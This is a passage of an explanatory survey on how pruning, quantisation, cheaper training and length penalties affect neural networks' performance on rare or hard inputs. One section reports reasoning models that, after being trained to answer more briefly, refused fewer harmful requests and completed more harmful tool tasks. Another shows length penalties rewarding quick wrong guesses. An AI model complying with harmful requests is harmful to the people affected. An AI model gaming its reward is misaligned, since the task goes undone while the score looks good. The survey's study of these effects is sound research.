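Someone who studies the finished system sees only the first row, where all three explanations predict the same result. Collecting more failures of the same kind doesn't help separate the explanations. A researcher has to vary the data and the time independently to do that.

Comparisons between products rarely isolate the effect of a single change. OpenAI changed both the training and the reasoning time between GPT-4 and o1. Waymo's November 2025 software update made multiple changes to how its cars behave around school buses, so even a clear drop in violations would not have shown which change was responsible.

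KataGo comes closest to filling in the table, because researchers varied its search and its developers retrained it on rare positions. Both changes helped, which resembles the last column, but new attackers still won about half the games against the two combined. Even these results concern the time a program has after training. Additional time can make up for a gap in what a network has learned, even if a lack of time didn't cause the gap. To show that it did, someone would have to train copies of KataGo under different limits on computation.

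## Experiments with pruned, quantised and cheaply trained networks

An easier experiment is to compress an ordinary network and measure which answers change. Pruning removes some of the network's weights, and quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits. Both mainly save memory. A pruned network usually has as many layers as before, so it takes as many sequential steps, and an ordinary chip still multiplies by the zeros that replace the removed weights unless its software skips them. Most of these experiments therefore test the effect of reducing a network's capacity rather than its computing time.

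### How pruning and quantisation work

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least:

1. Train the network as usual.
2. Rank the weights by size, ignoring the sign, so that −0.3 ranks above 0.1.
3. Choose a sparsity, which is the share of weights to remove, and set that share of the smallest weights to zero.
4. In some versions, train the remaining weights further so that they can compensate.

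Some versions prune in stages during training instead of all at once.

A simplified example suggests why this might harm rare cases. Most training includes weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. Suppose that each type of input has its own weight w, which would ideally be 1. If the type makes up a share p of the training data and the penalty has strength d, training minimises

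p(1 − w)² + d × w²,

which gives w = p/(p + d). With d = 0.01, the weight is 0.98 for a type that makes up half the data, 0.5 for one that makes up 1 in 100, and 0.09 for one that makes up 1 in 1,000. The smallest weights belong to the rarest types, so magnitude pruning removes those first. In a real network most weights serve many types of input at once, so the effect should be less regular.

Quantisation rounds the weights instead:

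1. Find the largest weight in a layer, again ignoring the sign, and call it M.
2. Divide the range from −M to M into equal steps. With 4 bits the step can be M/7, and with 8 bits M/127.
3. Round each weight to the nearest step and store only the number of steps.

If M, the largest weight in magnitude, is 1, a weight of 0.40 becomes 0.43 with 4 bits and 0.402 with 8. A weight of 0.05 becomes 0 with 4 bits, so coarse quantisation also prunes the smallest weights. One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for all the others. If M is 4, every weight below about 0.29 in magnitude becomes 0 with 4 bits.

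### Disagreements between full and pruned networks

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) examined how compression affects image networks beyond their average accuracy. They pruned weights gradually during training and restored removed weights that later proved useful. Networks that start from different random weights disagree on some images even without pruning, so the researchers trained 30 networks at each sparsity level.

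For each test image, they compared the most common answer among the 30 full networks with that among the 30 pruned ones. If the two differed, they called the image a pruning identified exemplar, or PIE. They also tested whether each class of object had gained or lost accuracy relative to the average. The table gives their results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images.

| Network | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | PIEs |
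|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy by only 0.8 points, but accuracy on 170 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. The losses were larger than the gains, so a small set of classes accounted for much of the lost accuracy.

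The smallest counts in the table mean little. Hooker and colleagues used a 5% significance threshold, and 1,000 tests at that threshold produce about 50 false positives when nothing has changed. The counts of 58 and 68 are barely above that, while 372 and 637 are far too high to be explained by chance. Storing weights with 16 bits hardly affected accuracy but produced about 2,000 PIEs, so many of those images probably reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

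Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation does less uneven damage than heavy pruning. Their figures support this for networks of similar size. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts their size to a quarter and affected 119 classes, while removing 70% of the weights affected 372. But removing only 30% of the weights gave the same average accuracy as 8-bit quantisation and affected fewer classes (68). In these figures, quantisation saves more memory for a given loss of accuracy but does not spread that loss more evenly.

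Fixed-point quantisation also rounds the values that pass between layers, which requires an estimate of their range. The researchers estimated this range from the first 100 training examples of each dataset. A type of input that occurs once in 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of being absent from 100 random examples. If such inputs produce unusually large values, the quantised network may cut them off.

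### Whether the affected images are rare or hard

Hooker and colleagues interpret their results as a loss on "the long-tail of less frequent instances". ImageNet is a poor test of that, because most of its classes have a similar number of training images. To find out what the PIEs had in common, the team asked 85 volunteers to examine 1,230 images without telling them which were PIEs.

| Feature | PIEs | Other images |
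|---|---|---|
| Needs a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Shows several objects that could be the answer | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Has a wrong or inadequate label | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Has blur, added text or similar damage | 13.7% | 14.4% |

These features describe difficulty and ambiguity, not rarity. The full networks also did poorly on the PIEs identified at 90% sparsity, classifying 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 81.2% of other images. Where an image was mislabelled, pruning may even have removed an error that the full network had learned. However, a follow-up by the same group, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), reports that pruning disproportionately harmed performance on underrepresented features in celebrity photographs.

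The 2019 experiments also tested the networks on images unlike the training data, made by adding noise, blur, fog and other damage to the ImageNet test set. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by 4.1 points on ordinary images and by 12.6, 13.0 and 16.9 points on images with three kinds of pixel noise. On the nine other kinds of damage in the detailed results, it fell by 4.0 to 6.0 points. The pruned networks were therefore much more fragile to noise, but not to every unfamiliar input.

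On 7,500 natural photographs chosen because networks misclassify them, accuracy fell by 60% in relative terms. But the full networks classified only 0.89% of them correctly, so the drop equals about 40 photographs.

### Rare diseases in medical images

Medical data are a better test of rarity, because some diseases are far more common than others. In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used two large collections of chest X-rays in which the number of training images per finding ranges from under 100 to over 70,000. They trained 30 networks on each collection, then pruned up to 95% of the networks' weights.

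The measure was average precision. The network ranks all the X-rays by how strongly it predicts a disease. At each true case, precision is the share of true cases among the X-rays ranked up to and including that case, and average precision is the mean of these values. If the only two true cases rank first and fourth, average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75.

Average performance across all diseases did not fall significantly until Holste and colleagues had removed 65% of the weights on one collection and 60% on the other. Performance on individual diseases declined at different points. For each disease, they recorded the sparsity, or share of weights removed, at which average precision first fell by 20%. They compared this with the disease's frequency using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

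| Relationship with how common a disease is | NIH collection | MIMIC collection |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity at which it first loses 20% of its precision | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Relative change in precision at 95% sparsity | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Performance generally fell earlier and further with pruning for rarer diseases. In the NIH collection, the five rarest findings appeared 3 to 15 times as often among the X-rays on which full and pruned networks disagreed most. Performance also fell in similar ways for diseases that often occur together, so sharing features with a common disease may partly protect performance on a rare one.

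Six radiologists then judged 240 of the X-rays. They rated the disagreement cases as harder on average (2.5 against 2.05 on a five-point scale), but the difference was not statistically significant. Disagreement was clearly linked to rarity, but its link to difficulty for people was uncertain, which is almost the reverse of Hooker's pattern.

The 20% threshold is relative, which complicates the comparison. A fall from 0.10 to 0.08 counts as much as one from 0.70 to 0.56, so a disease that the full network already detects poorly needs only a small absolute loss to reach the threshold. The researchers also did not vary how common each disease was in the training data, so they could not separate rarity from whatever else distinguishes rare diseases. They could have tested the effect of rarity by removing most of the training images of a common disease and checking whether its detection then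 declined earlier.

### Four ways to prune

Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, extended this work to a collection of skin images and a second network design. They compared four pruning methods at up to 95% sparsity. L1 pruning removes the weights with the smallest magnitudes, while random pruning ignores the weights' values. SNIP keeps the weights whose removal would change the training error most, and GraSP is designed to preserve the signals that let a network learn.

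A disease's frequency correlated positively with the sparsity at which the network lost 20% of its precision on that disease. The correlations were, in the paper's words, "consistently high" across the methods, datasets and network designs, although individual diseases departed from the trend. The link that Holste and colleagues found therefore extends beyond magnitude pruning and chest X-rays.

SNIP preserved performance best. L1 pruning was competitive at low and moderate sparsity but collapsed at higher sparsity, and random pruning did severe damage almost at once. Khalid and colleagues suggest that SNIP keeps connections needed to recognise rare diseases. However, they trained the networks after pruning with SNIP and GraSP, which let the remaining weights adapt, but not after L1 or random pruning. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the choice of weights from the benefit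 of further training.

The study proposes that networks train on so many examples of common diseases that they develop several overlapping ways to recognise them, while recognition of a rare disease depends on fewer weights. Removing a given share of weights would then be more likely to break recognition of the rare disease. This explanation is similar to the weight decay calculation above. Neither the study's results nor that calculation establishes which weights a trained network uses to recognise a rare disease.

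### Damage from the procedure

Some of the unevenness that researchers attribute to pruning comes from fine-tuning, the further training that pruned networks often receive. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this in a vision transformer. Fine-tuning without any pruning changed the accuracy of individual classes with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Removing 70% of the weights added changes of about the same size, 5.7 points. A researcher who compared only the original network with the pruned and fine-tuned one would have attributed both sets of changes to pruning.

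At 90% sparsity, the damage was more consistent between pruning methods. Magnitude pruning and Wanda harmed largely the same classes, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Some classes therefore seem vulnerable to losing weights, whichever method removes them.

*Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) examined small networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices. It found that most of the damage to particular classes occurred because pruning each layer separately can leave too few weights in the layer that receives the data, a problem that can be removed. This does not explain Hooker's results, because the image networks in that work had thousands of weights in that layer and the standard software left it unpruned. *Input-Layer Starvation* also cites a proof by Aidan Good and colleagues that pruning can distort the accuracy of individual classes even when all classes are equally common.

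### Quantised language models

Developers have a strong reason to quantise language models, because the largest have hundreds of billions of weights. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), Kelly Marchisio and colleagues found that languages written in non-Latin scripts suffered most. Automatic tests also understated the damage, showing an average drop of 1.7% in Japanese, while human judges who compared answers to realistic requests reported a drop of 16%. Rarity may not explain these losses, though, because Japanese is not a rare language, and a script can also be harder for a model because of how the software divides it into symbols.

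Anmol Mekala and colleagues tested quantised models on long inputs in *Does Quantization Affect Models' Performance on Long-Context Tasks?* (2025). On average, 8-bit versions lost only about 0.8% of their accuracy. Some 4-bit versions lost far more, up to 59% on tasks with long inputs, and the losses tended to be worse in languages other than English. The losses also depended heavily on the model. With the same 4-bit method on the same task, Llama-3.1 70B lost 32%, while Qwen-2.5 72B, a model of similar size, lost little.

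The pattern is similar for hard reasoning. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports almost no loss from 8-bit quantisation, or from 4-bit weights when the other values keep 16 bits. More aggressive compression did more harm, and how much depended on the difficulty of the task.

Quantisation could reduce accuracy more on long and difficult tasks even if it damages every step equally. Suppose it raises the chance of a mistake from 0.1% to 0.2% per step, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. Success then falls from 99.0% to 98.0% on a 10-step task, and from about 61% to 37% on a 500-step task. The larger drop comes from the number of steps, not from any special weakness on rare inputs. The results on languages are closer to a test of rarity, but none of the three studies varied how often a language appeared in training.

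### Cheaper training

Developers can also save money when training a network. *No Free Efficiency* (Liu, Sakuma and colleagues, 2026) compared image networks that reached almost the same accuracy at different training costs. In some comparisons, the cheaper network learned from a smaller set of images that a scoring method had rated as most valuable, while the other learned from a larger set of low-rated images. In others, the cheaper network had been pretrained on a general collection and needed fewer images for the task, while the other started from scratch.

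An attack then changed the pixels of each test image in small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error. The table gives the average number of steps at which the network was still right.

| Task | Many low-rated images | Few high-rated images | Trained from nothing | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3.85 | 1.33 | 3.58 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, transformer design | 0.70 | 0.18 | 3.22 | 0.11 |
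| TinyImageNet | 20.89 | 10.46 | 14.03 | 3.64 |
| PubFig83 (faces) | 2.34 | 1.30 | 1.83 | 0.41 |

In all eight comparisons, the network trained on the smaller set of images was easier to fool. In the first pair, accuracy on unaltered images was 48.07% for the larger set and 47.97% for the smaller one, so average accuracy did not show the difference in robustness. The networks trained on smaller sets also leaked more information about which images they were trained on.

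These were adversarial and privacy attacks, not tests on rare natural inputs. Dataset size also differs within each pair, because Liu and colleagues adjusted it to match accuracies. The high-rated images were also different ones, mostly easy and typical according to the paper. The network may have been fragile because it saw fewer images or fewer unusual ones.

Pre-training uses a great deal of computation and saves money only for developers who reuse the pre-trained network. Both networks in each pair had the same design, so the cheaply trained one was no faster at answering.

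The study includes three 7-billion-parameter language models trained for mathematics. Two were trained with a simplified method that skips a stage of training on worked examples. All three solved more than 98% of ordinary problems. On altered versions of the problems, the conventionally trained model scored 89.3% and the other two 82.0% and 82.3%. Further training on film reviews did far more damage to one of the simplified models, whose average across seven mathematics tests fell from 53.7% to 20.8%. The training methods differed in several ways, so it is unclear which simplification was responsible.

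### Memorising rare examples

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, published in 2020, the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman gave a reason why a network might need spare capacity for rare cases. He measured how far a network has memorised a training example by the difference between two probabilities:

chance of a right answer on the example when it is in the training data − the same chance when it is left out.

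If a network gets a photograph right 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time without training on it, the score is the difference, 0.75, which means the network has not learned the answer from the other photographs.

Memorisation can improve accuracy on new inputs when there are many rare types. Suppose a network trains on 10,000 images, and 2,000 rare types each make up 1 in 10,000 of all images, or 20% in total. About 37% of these types appear exactly once in the training data, and they account for about 7.4% of future images. A network that treats single examples as noise may get all of those images wrong, while one that stores them has a chance of recognising the next image of the same type.

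Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory in 2020 by training thousands of image networks on random subsets of the same data. Removing the memorised examples reduced accuracy on new images more than removing the same number of randomly chosen examples.

If a network stores individual examples in weights that contribute little to anything else, that would explain why pruning can damage rare cases while leaving average performance almost unchanged. Hooker and colleagues also suggest that full networks use much of their capacity to store such examples, but neither they nor the medical studies measured memorisation.

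Single examples can also be errors. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) built training sets in which 20% of the images were atypical and another 20% had random labels. After ordinary training, the networks gave both groups similarly low probabilities, so a developer could not use those probabilities to tell them apart. When the researchers added shifted and mirrored copies of the images that the network was least sure about, the atypical images became easier, but the mislabelled ones mostly did not.

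In one version of the CIFAR-10 experiment, the targeted copies raised accuracy on new images from 60.7% to 83.1%. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, they raised it from 36.7% to 48.8%, less than the 54.3% achieved by altering all the images. D'souza and colleagues' work also helps explain Hooker's results, in which pruning affected both unusual and wrongly labelled images. It does no harm if a pruned network stops reproducing a wrong label, but this counts as a disagreement just as much as a changed answer on an unusual image does.

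### When smaller networks do better

Some pruned networks are more robust than the full ones. In *A Winning Hand* (2021), James Diffenderfer and colleagues compared several pruning methods on images with noise, blur and similar damage. Gradual magnitude pruning, which Hooker's team had used, tended to reduce robustness, but "lottery ticket"-style methods did not. One such method trains a network, prunes it, returns the remaining weights to their values from early in training and trains them again. The networks these methods produced were about as accurate as full-sized ones on ordinary images and matched or exceeded them on damaged images, in some cases with only one bit per weight.

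A small network does not have to be fragile, but its robustness depends heavily on how the developer makes it small. The experiments measured average accuracy on damaged images, however, and a network could improve on that average while losing accuracy on a rare class.

Extra capacity can even harm a rare group. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on Waterbirds and a set of celebrity photographs, giving rare groups more weight. Beyond the size needed to fit all the training examples, larger networks had better average accuracy but worse accuracy on the worst group.

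Their explanation also involves memorisation. On Waterbirds, a large network can judge nearly every training image by its background and memorise the 240 birds that appear against the wrong one. Details that identify one particular waterbird on land, such as the angle of a branch, do not help the network classify others. A small network cannot store all the exceptions, so when training gives them enough weight, it has to rely more on the bird itself.

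The researchers found that discarding most of the common images solved much of the problem. With only 56 images left of each combination of bird and background, half the birds appear against the wrong background, so judging by background no longer reduces the number of images to memorise. Large networks then did well on the rare groups, despite having less data.

The effect of network size on the worst group depends on the training objective. Alan Pham and colleagues reported in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) that with ordinary training, which gives rare groups no extra weight, larger networks did not do worse on the worst group and sometimes did better. On Waterbirds, larger pre-trained networks consistently did better.

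Feldman's and Sagawa's accounts are compatible, because a memorised example is useful only if later cases share the details the network has stored. A hernia that appears in a handful of training X-rays may look much like the next patient's, and a pruned network that no longer recognises it has lost something useful. If the network instead recognised those X-rays by a mark on the film, pruning would remove nothing that could have helped the next patient.

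## Training models to reason in fewer steps

Pruning and quantisation mainly save memory, but shortening a language model's written reasoning saves time. The model runs its network once for every token (a word or part of a word), so reasoning in 2,000 tokens instead of 4,000 takes about half as many sequential steps. Developers who reward short reasoning train the model directly for speed, so experiments on this method come closer to testing the strong claim than experiments on compressed networks do. However, most of them measure performance on hard questions, not rare ones.

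### How a length penalty works

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics suits this method because a program can check the final answer. A common version, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same question, often 16.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
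3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the attempt's advantage.
4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

A length penalty changes the reward in step 2. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, tested a simple version:

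reward = correctness − length / maximum length,

where correctness is 1 or 0. This penalty is uniform, because an extra token costs the same on every question.

Suppose the maximum is 10,000 tokens and the question is hard. A quick guess takes 1,000 tokens and is always wrong, while a full attempt takes 9,000 tokens and is right half the time. The model makes two quick guesses and two full attempts.

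| Attempt | Advantage without the penalty | Reward with the penalty | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick guess, wrong | −0.58 | −0.1 | +0.39 |
| Quick guess, wrong | −0.58 | −0.1 | +0.39 |
| Full attempt, wrong | −0.58 | −0.9 | −1.69 |
| Full attempt, right | +1.73 | +0.1 | +0.91 |

The advantages of the two full attempts add up to +1.15 without the penalty, so training favours working through the problem. The penalty lowers the sum to −0.78, and training then favours guessing even though the guesses never succeed. A full attempt uses 8,000 more tokens, which adds 0.8 to its penalty, so it would have to raise the chance of a right answer by more than 80 percentage points to earn a higher expected reward than a guess.

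If all the attempts fail, their rewards differ only because of the penalty, so the shortest wrong answer has the highest advantage. Without the penalty, every reward would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the question. Making the penalty smaller, even 1,000 times smaller, doesn't change the advantages in this case, because the standard deviation in step 3 shrinks by the same factor.

### Varying the strength of the penalty

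In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid rewarding quick wrong answers. Their program records the shortest right answer the model has found for each question. A right answer up to 10% longer than that earns a reward of 1, a longer right answer earns less, and a wrong answer earns 0. To choose the reward for longer right answers, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at four settings.

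The table gives results on two tests. MATH-500 has 500 problems of mixed difficulty, and AIME 2024 has 30 harder problems from an American mathematics competition.

| Reward for a long right answer | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens per answer | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 81.0% | 4,636 | 27.9% | 12,019 |
| 0.7 | 84.8% | 2,343 | 35.8% | 7,557 |
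| 0.5 | 82.2% | 1,417 | 28.8% | 5,350 |
| 0.3 | 70.4% | 651 | 16.9% | 2,781 |
| 0 | 43.6% | 314 | 7.9% | 1,510 |

This is a direct test of speed pressure, since only the reward for long right answers changed between the four settings. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 reduced accuracy by 2.6 points on MATH-500 and by 7.0 points on AIME 2024. AIME 2024, the harder test, lost a larger share of its accuracy at every step. At 0, it lost 78%, against 49% for MATH-500, although MATH-500 lost more points because its accuracy started higher. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, though, so 7 points is about two problems.

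At the harshest setting, the model wrote very short, mostly wrong answers. A long correct answer earned no more than a wrong one at that setting, so training did not reward the model for finishing a long solution. Bian and colleagues chose a setting of 0.5, which kept accuracy slightly above the original model's. But accuracy was lower than at 0.7, so the stronger penalty still reduced it.

The plain penalty had a less predictable effect. When He and colleagues used it on the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, answers at first became shorter without losing accuracy. Later the average length rose again, mainly because wrong answers grew longer. They suspect that continued pressure to shorten answers damaged the model's ability to complete a valid solution, so it produced more incoherent text. If so, training a model to answer faster can eventually make it slower and less accurate.

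### How far reasoning can shrink

*CRISP* (2026) describes a way to shorten reasoning without putting length in the reward. Training uses two copies of the same model, one of which is instructed to be concise. The other copy writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards those of the instructed copy. Every 50 steps, the newly trained version becomes the new instructed copy, which makes the target more concise. The method does not use the correct answers.

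In one training run with Qwen3-8B, accuracy stayed near 95% on MATH-500 and between roughly 70% and 74% on AIME 2024 until answers were about half their original length. As further training shortened the MATH-500 answers to about 42% of their original length, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to about 57%, a drop equal to four or five of its 30 problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell later, to about 93%, so a developer tracking only that benchmark would have noticed the decline late.

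Changing the wording of the instruction produced a similar pattern. One version told the model to be direct on every problem, and the other also told it not to skip necessary steps on difficult problems.

| Qwen3-8B | Reduction in length on MATH-500 | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 95.7% | 76.2% | 70.4% |
| Instruction that protects difficult problems | 32% | 95.7% | 75.0% | 65.8% |
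| Same instruction for every problem | 57% | 95.7% | 72.9% | 58.8% |

MATH-500 accuracy was the same in all three cases, but AIME 2025 accuracy fell by 4.6 points with one instruction and 11.6 with the other. The model also lost about 3 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, although the text of *CRISP* describes the losses outside mathematics as about one point.

Shorter reasoning can improve accuracy too. With the same instruction for every problem, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 93.0% to 96.3% on MATH-500, and an 8-billion-parameter model from another family improved on all five tests. According to the paper, this is because small risks of error accumulate over a long answer, as in the example of a quantised model on a 500-step task.

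Qwen3-14B originally used about 4,139 tokens per MATH-500 answer and was 93.0% accurate, as would be expected from an error rate of 1.75 per 100,000 tokens. At that rate, cutting the length by 56% would raise accuracy to about 96.9%, close to the observed 96.3%. But this explanation implies that shorter answers are always more accurate, because it doesn't account for the steps a solution needs. On AIME 2025, the same model's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 62.9%.

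### Questions that a model sometimes solves

Average accuracy also doesn't show for which questions answer length matters. He et al. sampled 64 answers to each question from three Qwen3 models with no length training. They sorted the questions into easy ones, which a model got right more than 75% of the time, hard ones, which it got right at most 25% of the time, and partly solvable ones in between. They then compared shorter and longer answers to the same question.

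Length made little difference on the easy and hard questions. On the partly solvable ones, accuracy was highest when an answer was about as long as the average right answer or slightly shorter, and lower when it was shorter or longer than that. Models from two other families showed broadly the same pattern, though less consistently. Nobody assigned the lengths in this comparison, so an answer may have been long because the model had already made a mistake. The lower accuracy of long answers doesn't prove that the extra text caused the mistakes.

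Few questions were partly solvable. MATH-500 had between 20 and 36 out of 500, depending on the model. As with the waterbirds on land, a large loss in such a small group hardly changes the average. If accuracy on 23 of these questions fell from 50% to 25%, the overall score would drop by 1.15 points.

### Evidence that accuracy need not fall

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that poor training methods cause much of the loss that other researchers attribute to length penalties. They used the simplest penalty, a limit of 4,000 tokens. An answer that exceeded the limit earned nothing, and a shorter right answer earned the full reward. They identified three problems and a remedy for each:

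- Cutting off answers made the rewards noisy, which distorted the comparison within small groups. They divided by the standard deviation of the whole training batch instead.
- The model's choice of words became too predictable, so it stopped exploring different solutions. A rule that limits the size of each training update was suppressing words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. They loosened it.
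- At first, all 16 attempts at nearly half the questions earned 0, mostly because they were too long. The model therefore learned mainly from questions that it could already answer briefly. They discarded groups in which every attempt earned the same reward and drew other questions.

With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter model shortened its answers by 69% on average, while its accuracy rose slightly on all five tests (from 55.4% to 55.6% on AIME 2024). A 1.5-billion-parameter model shortened its answers by 77%, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 29.8% to 34.4%. These results are strong evidence that large cuts in length need not reduce average accuracy, even on hard problems.

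The results were less favourable on a stronger model with 8 billion parameters. Its answers became 55% shorter, but accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5% on AIME 2024 and from 95.4% to 95.0% on MATH, while rising slightly on three other tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that the public training data was too easy for this model. They recovered the lost accuracy on AIME 2024 by keeping only the largest weight changes, scaling them down, and adding them to the original model. Answers were still 46% shorter than the original model's.

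The two models in each comparison had different amounts of reinforcement learning, which complicates the conclusion. This training can improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to length. In experiments by He and colleagues, reinforcement learning with no length term raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 52.7% to 54.8% and shortened its answers by 30%, though part of that shortening may have come from the 6,144-token limit during training. A model that keeps its original accuracy after training with a length penalty may still be less accurate than it would have been after similar training without one.

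All five tests in the DLER experiments were mathematical, and none measured performance on rare or shifted inputs. Bian and colleagues came closer by training on mathematics and testing on programming, science and general knowledge. Their 7-billion-parameter model's scores rose from 19.2% to 20.7% on programming, from 35.2% to 47.2% on science (GPQA) and from 63.9% to 65.1% on general knowledge, while its answers became about half as long.

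On GPQA, the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 16.0% to 25.4%, which is no better than guessing, since each question has four possible answers. The original model probably often failed to give a usable answer, for instance because it reached its length limit. Shorter reasoning would solve that problem without making the model any better at science. These tests do show that the training did not harm performance in other subjects, but they don't test rare cases within a familiar subject.

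### Refusals, unanswerable questions and other languages

In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for damage from shorter reasoning that accuracy tests in mathematics would miss. They compared six models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to versions trained to reason in fewer steps. They measured safety as the share of 400 harmful requests that a model refused, and resistance to hallucination (made-up answers) as the share of unanswerable questions that it recognised as unanswerable. They tested multilingual ability in 29 languages.

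The table shows selected results. L1 uses reinforcement learning to train a model to keep to a stated number of tokens. Thinkless trains a model to choose between short and long reasoning.

| Original model and method | Harmful requests refused | Unanswerable questions recognised | Multilingual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, L1 | 21.5% → 20.3% | 51.0% → 34.6% | 26.2% → 25.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Thinkless | 18.3% → 15.3% | 53.2% → 36.4% | 20.6% → 19.8% |
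| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, L1 | 30.5% → 29.0% | 60.2% → 56.4% | 35.5% → 39.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, L1 | 68.8% → 58.8% | 75.8% → 79.0% | 65.9% → 68.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction to be concise | 68.8% → 63.0% | 75.8% → 73.4% | 65.9% → 69.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, O1-Pruned | 64.2% → 54.2% | 67.4% → 73.0% | 61.3% → 69.0% |

The losses were sometimes large but followed no single pattern. The two smallest models became much worse at recognising unanswerable questions. Qwen3-8B became better at this after L1 training, but its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 10 points. In a separate test with tools, it also completed 61.7% of harmful tasks, up from 55.5%. A developer who tested only one of these abilities could have concluded that shortening the reasoning was harmless, or even useful.

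It is unclear how much of this damage comes from shorter reasoning. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on harmless material weakened a model's safety, so any additional training in mathematics might have reduced the L1 models' refusals somewhat. A comparison with models that received the same training without a length target would help separate the two causes. The instruction to be concise involves no training, and it also lowered Qwen3-8B's refusals by 5.8 points, which suggests that brevity itself had some effect on this model. The same instruction left the 7-billion-parameter model's refusals almost unchanged.

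Some of the damage seems avoidable. Zeng and colleagues also trained models on pairs of better and worse answers, chosen for both trustworthiness and length. This shortened reasoning by 19.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter model improved on all three measures. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate for harmful requests still fell by 3.8 points. A cut of 19.3% is fairly small, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the choice of examples and how much from the milder compression.

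### Penalties that relax on hard questions

If a uniform length penalty does the most harm on hard questions, an obvious remedy is to penalize length less on those questions. The training program then needs some indication of how hard each question is.

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, use the length of the answer itself. In their powered length penalty, a wrong answer earns 0 and a right answer earns

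1 + α / length^γ.

With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, a correct answer gets a reward of 1.1 if it is 1,600 tokens long and 1.2 if it is 400, so cutting 1,200 tokens adds 0.1. The same cut to a 10,000-token answer adds less than 0.003. Extra length therefore has almost no penalty on questions that need long answers.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with a length penalty on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, scored 55.7% on the harder AIME 2024. It had scored 54.7% before training, and a model trained with a penalty that ignores absolute length scored 48.7%. But accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92.6% to 90.1% as the average answer shrank from 1,629 tokens to 218. The penalty lowered accuracy on the easy test but not on the hard one, the reverse of the usual pattern.

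Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, use the solve rate, which is the share of the group's attempts that are right. Their adaptive length penalty gives

reward = correctness − β × length × solve rate,

where β sets the price per token. The solve rate in the formula never goes below one divided by the number of attempts. A question that the model solves in all 16 attempts thus has a penalty eight times as high as one that it solves twice.

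After this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used 21% of its tokens on the easier half of the problems. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, its accuracy was 80% on MATH-500 (81% before) and 24% on two years of AIME problems (22% before). That limit favours the trained model, because the original's AIME answers averaged 3,906 tokens and many must have reached the limit unfinished.

Xiang and colleagues also mixed AIME problems into a set of easier ones, at shares from 0% to 12%, to imitate ordinary use with an occasional hard case. The trained model's overall accuracy stayed above 75%, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on the occasional hard case. If the model failed every AIME problem, its score on a set with 12% of them would fall by less than 3 points. The test also didn't cover unfamiliar kinds of hard problems, since the training data included earlier AIME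 problems.

Bian and colleagues point out that adjusting only the reward can fail, because dividing by the group's standard deviation during training can cancel the adjustment. When no attempt solves a question, every reward in the adaptive formula is the length times the same small number. The division removes that number, so training favours the shortest wrong answer as strongly as it would under a uniform penalty. To avoid this, they divide by the number of right answers instead.

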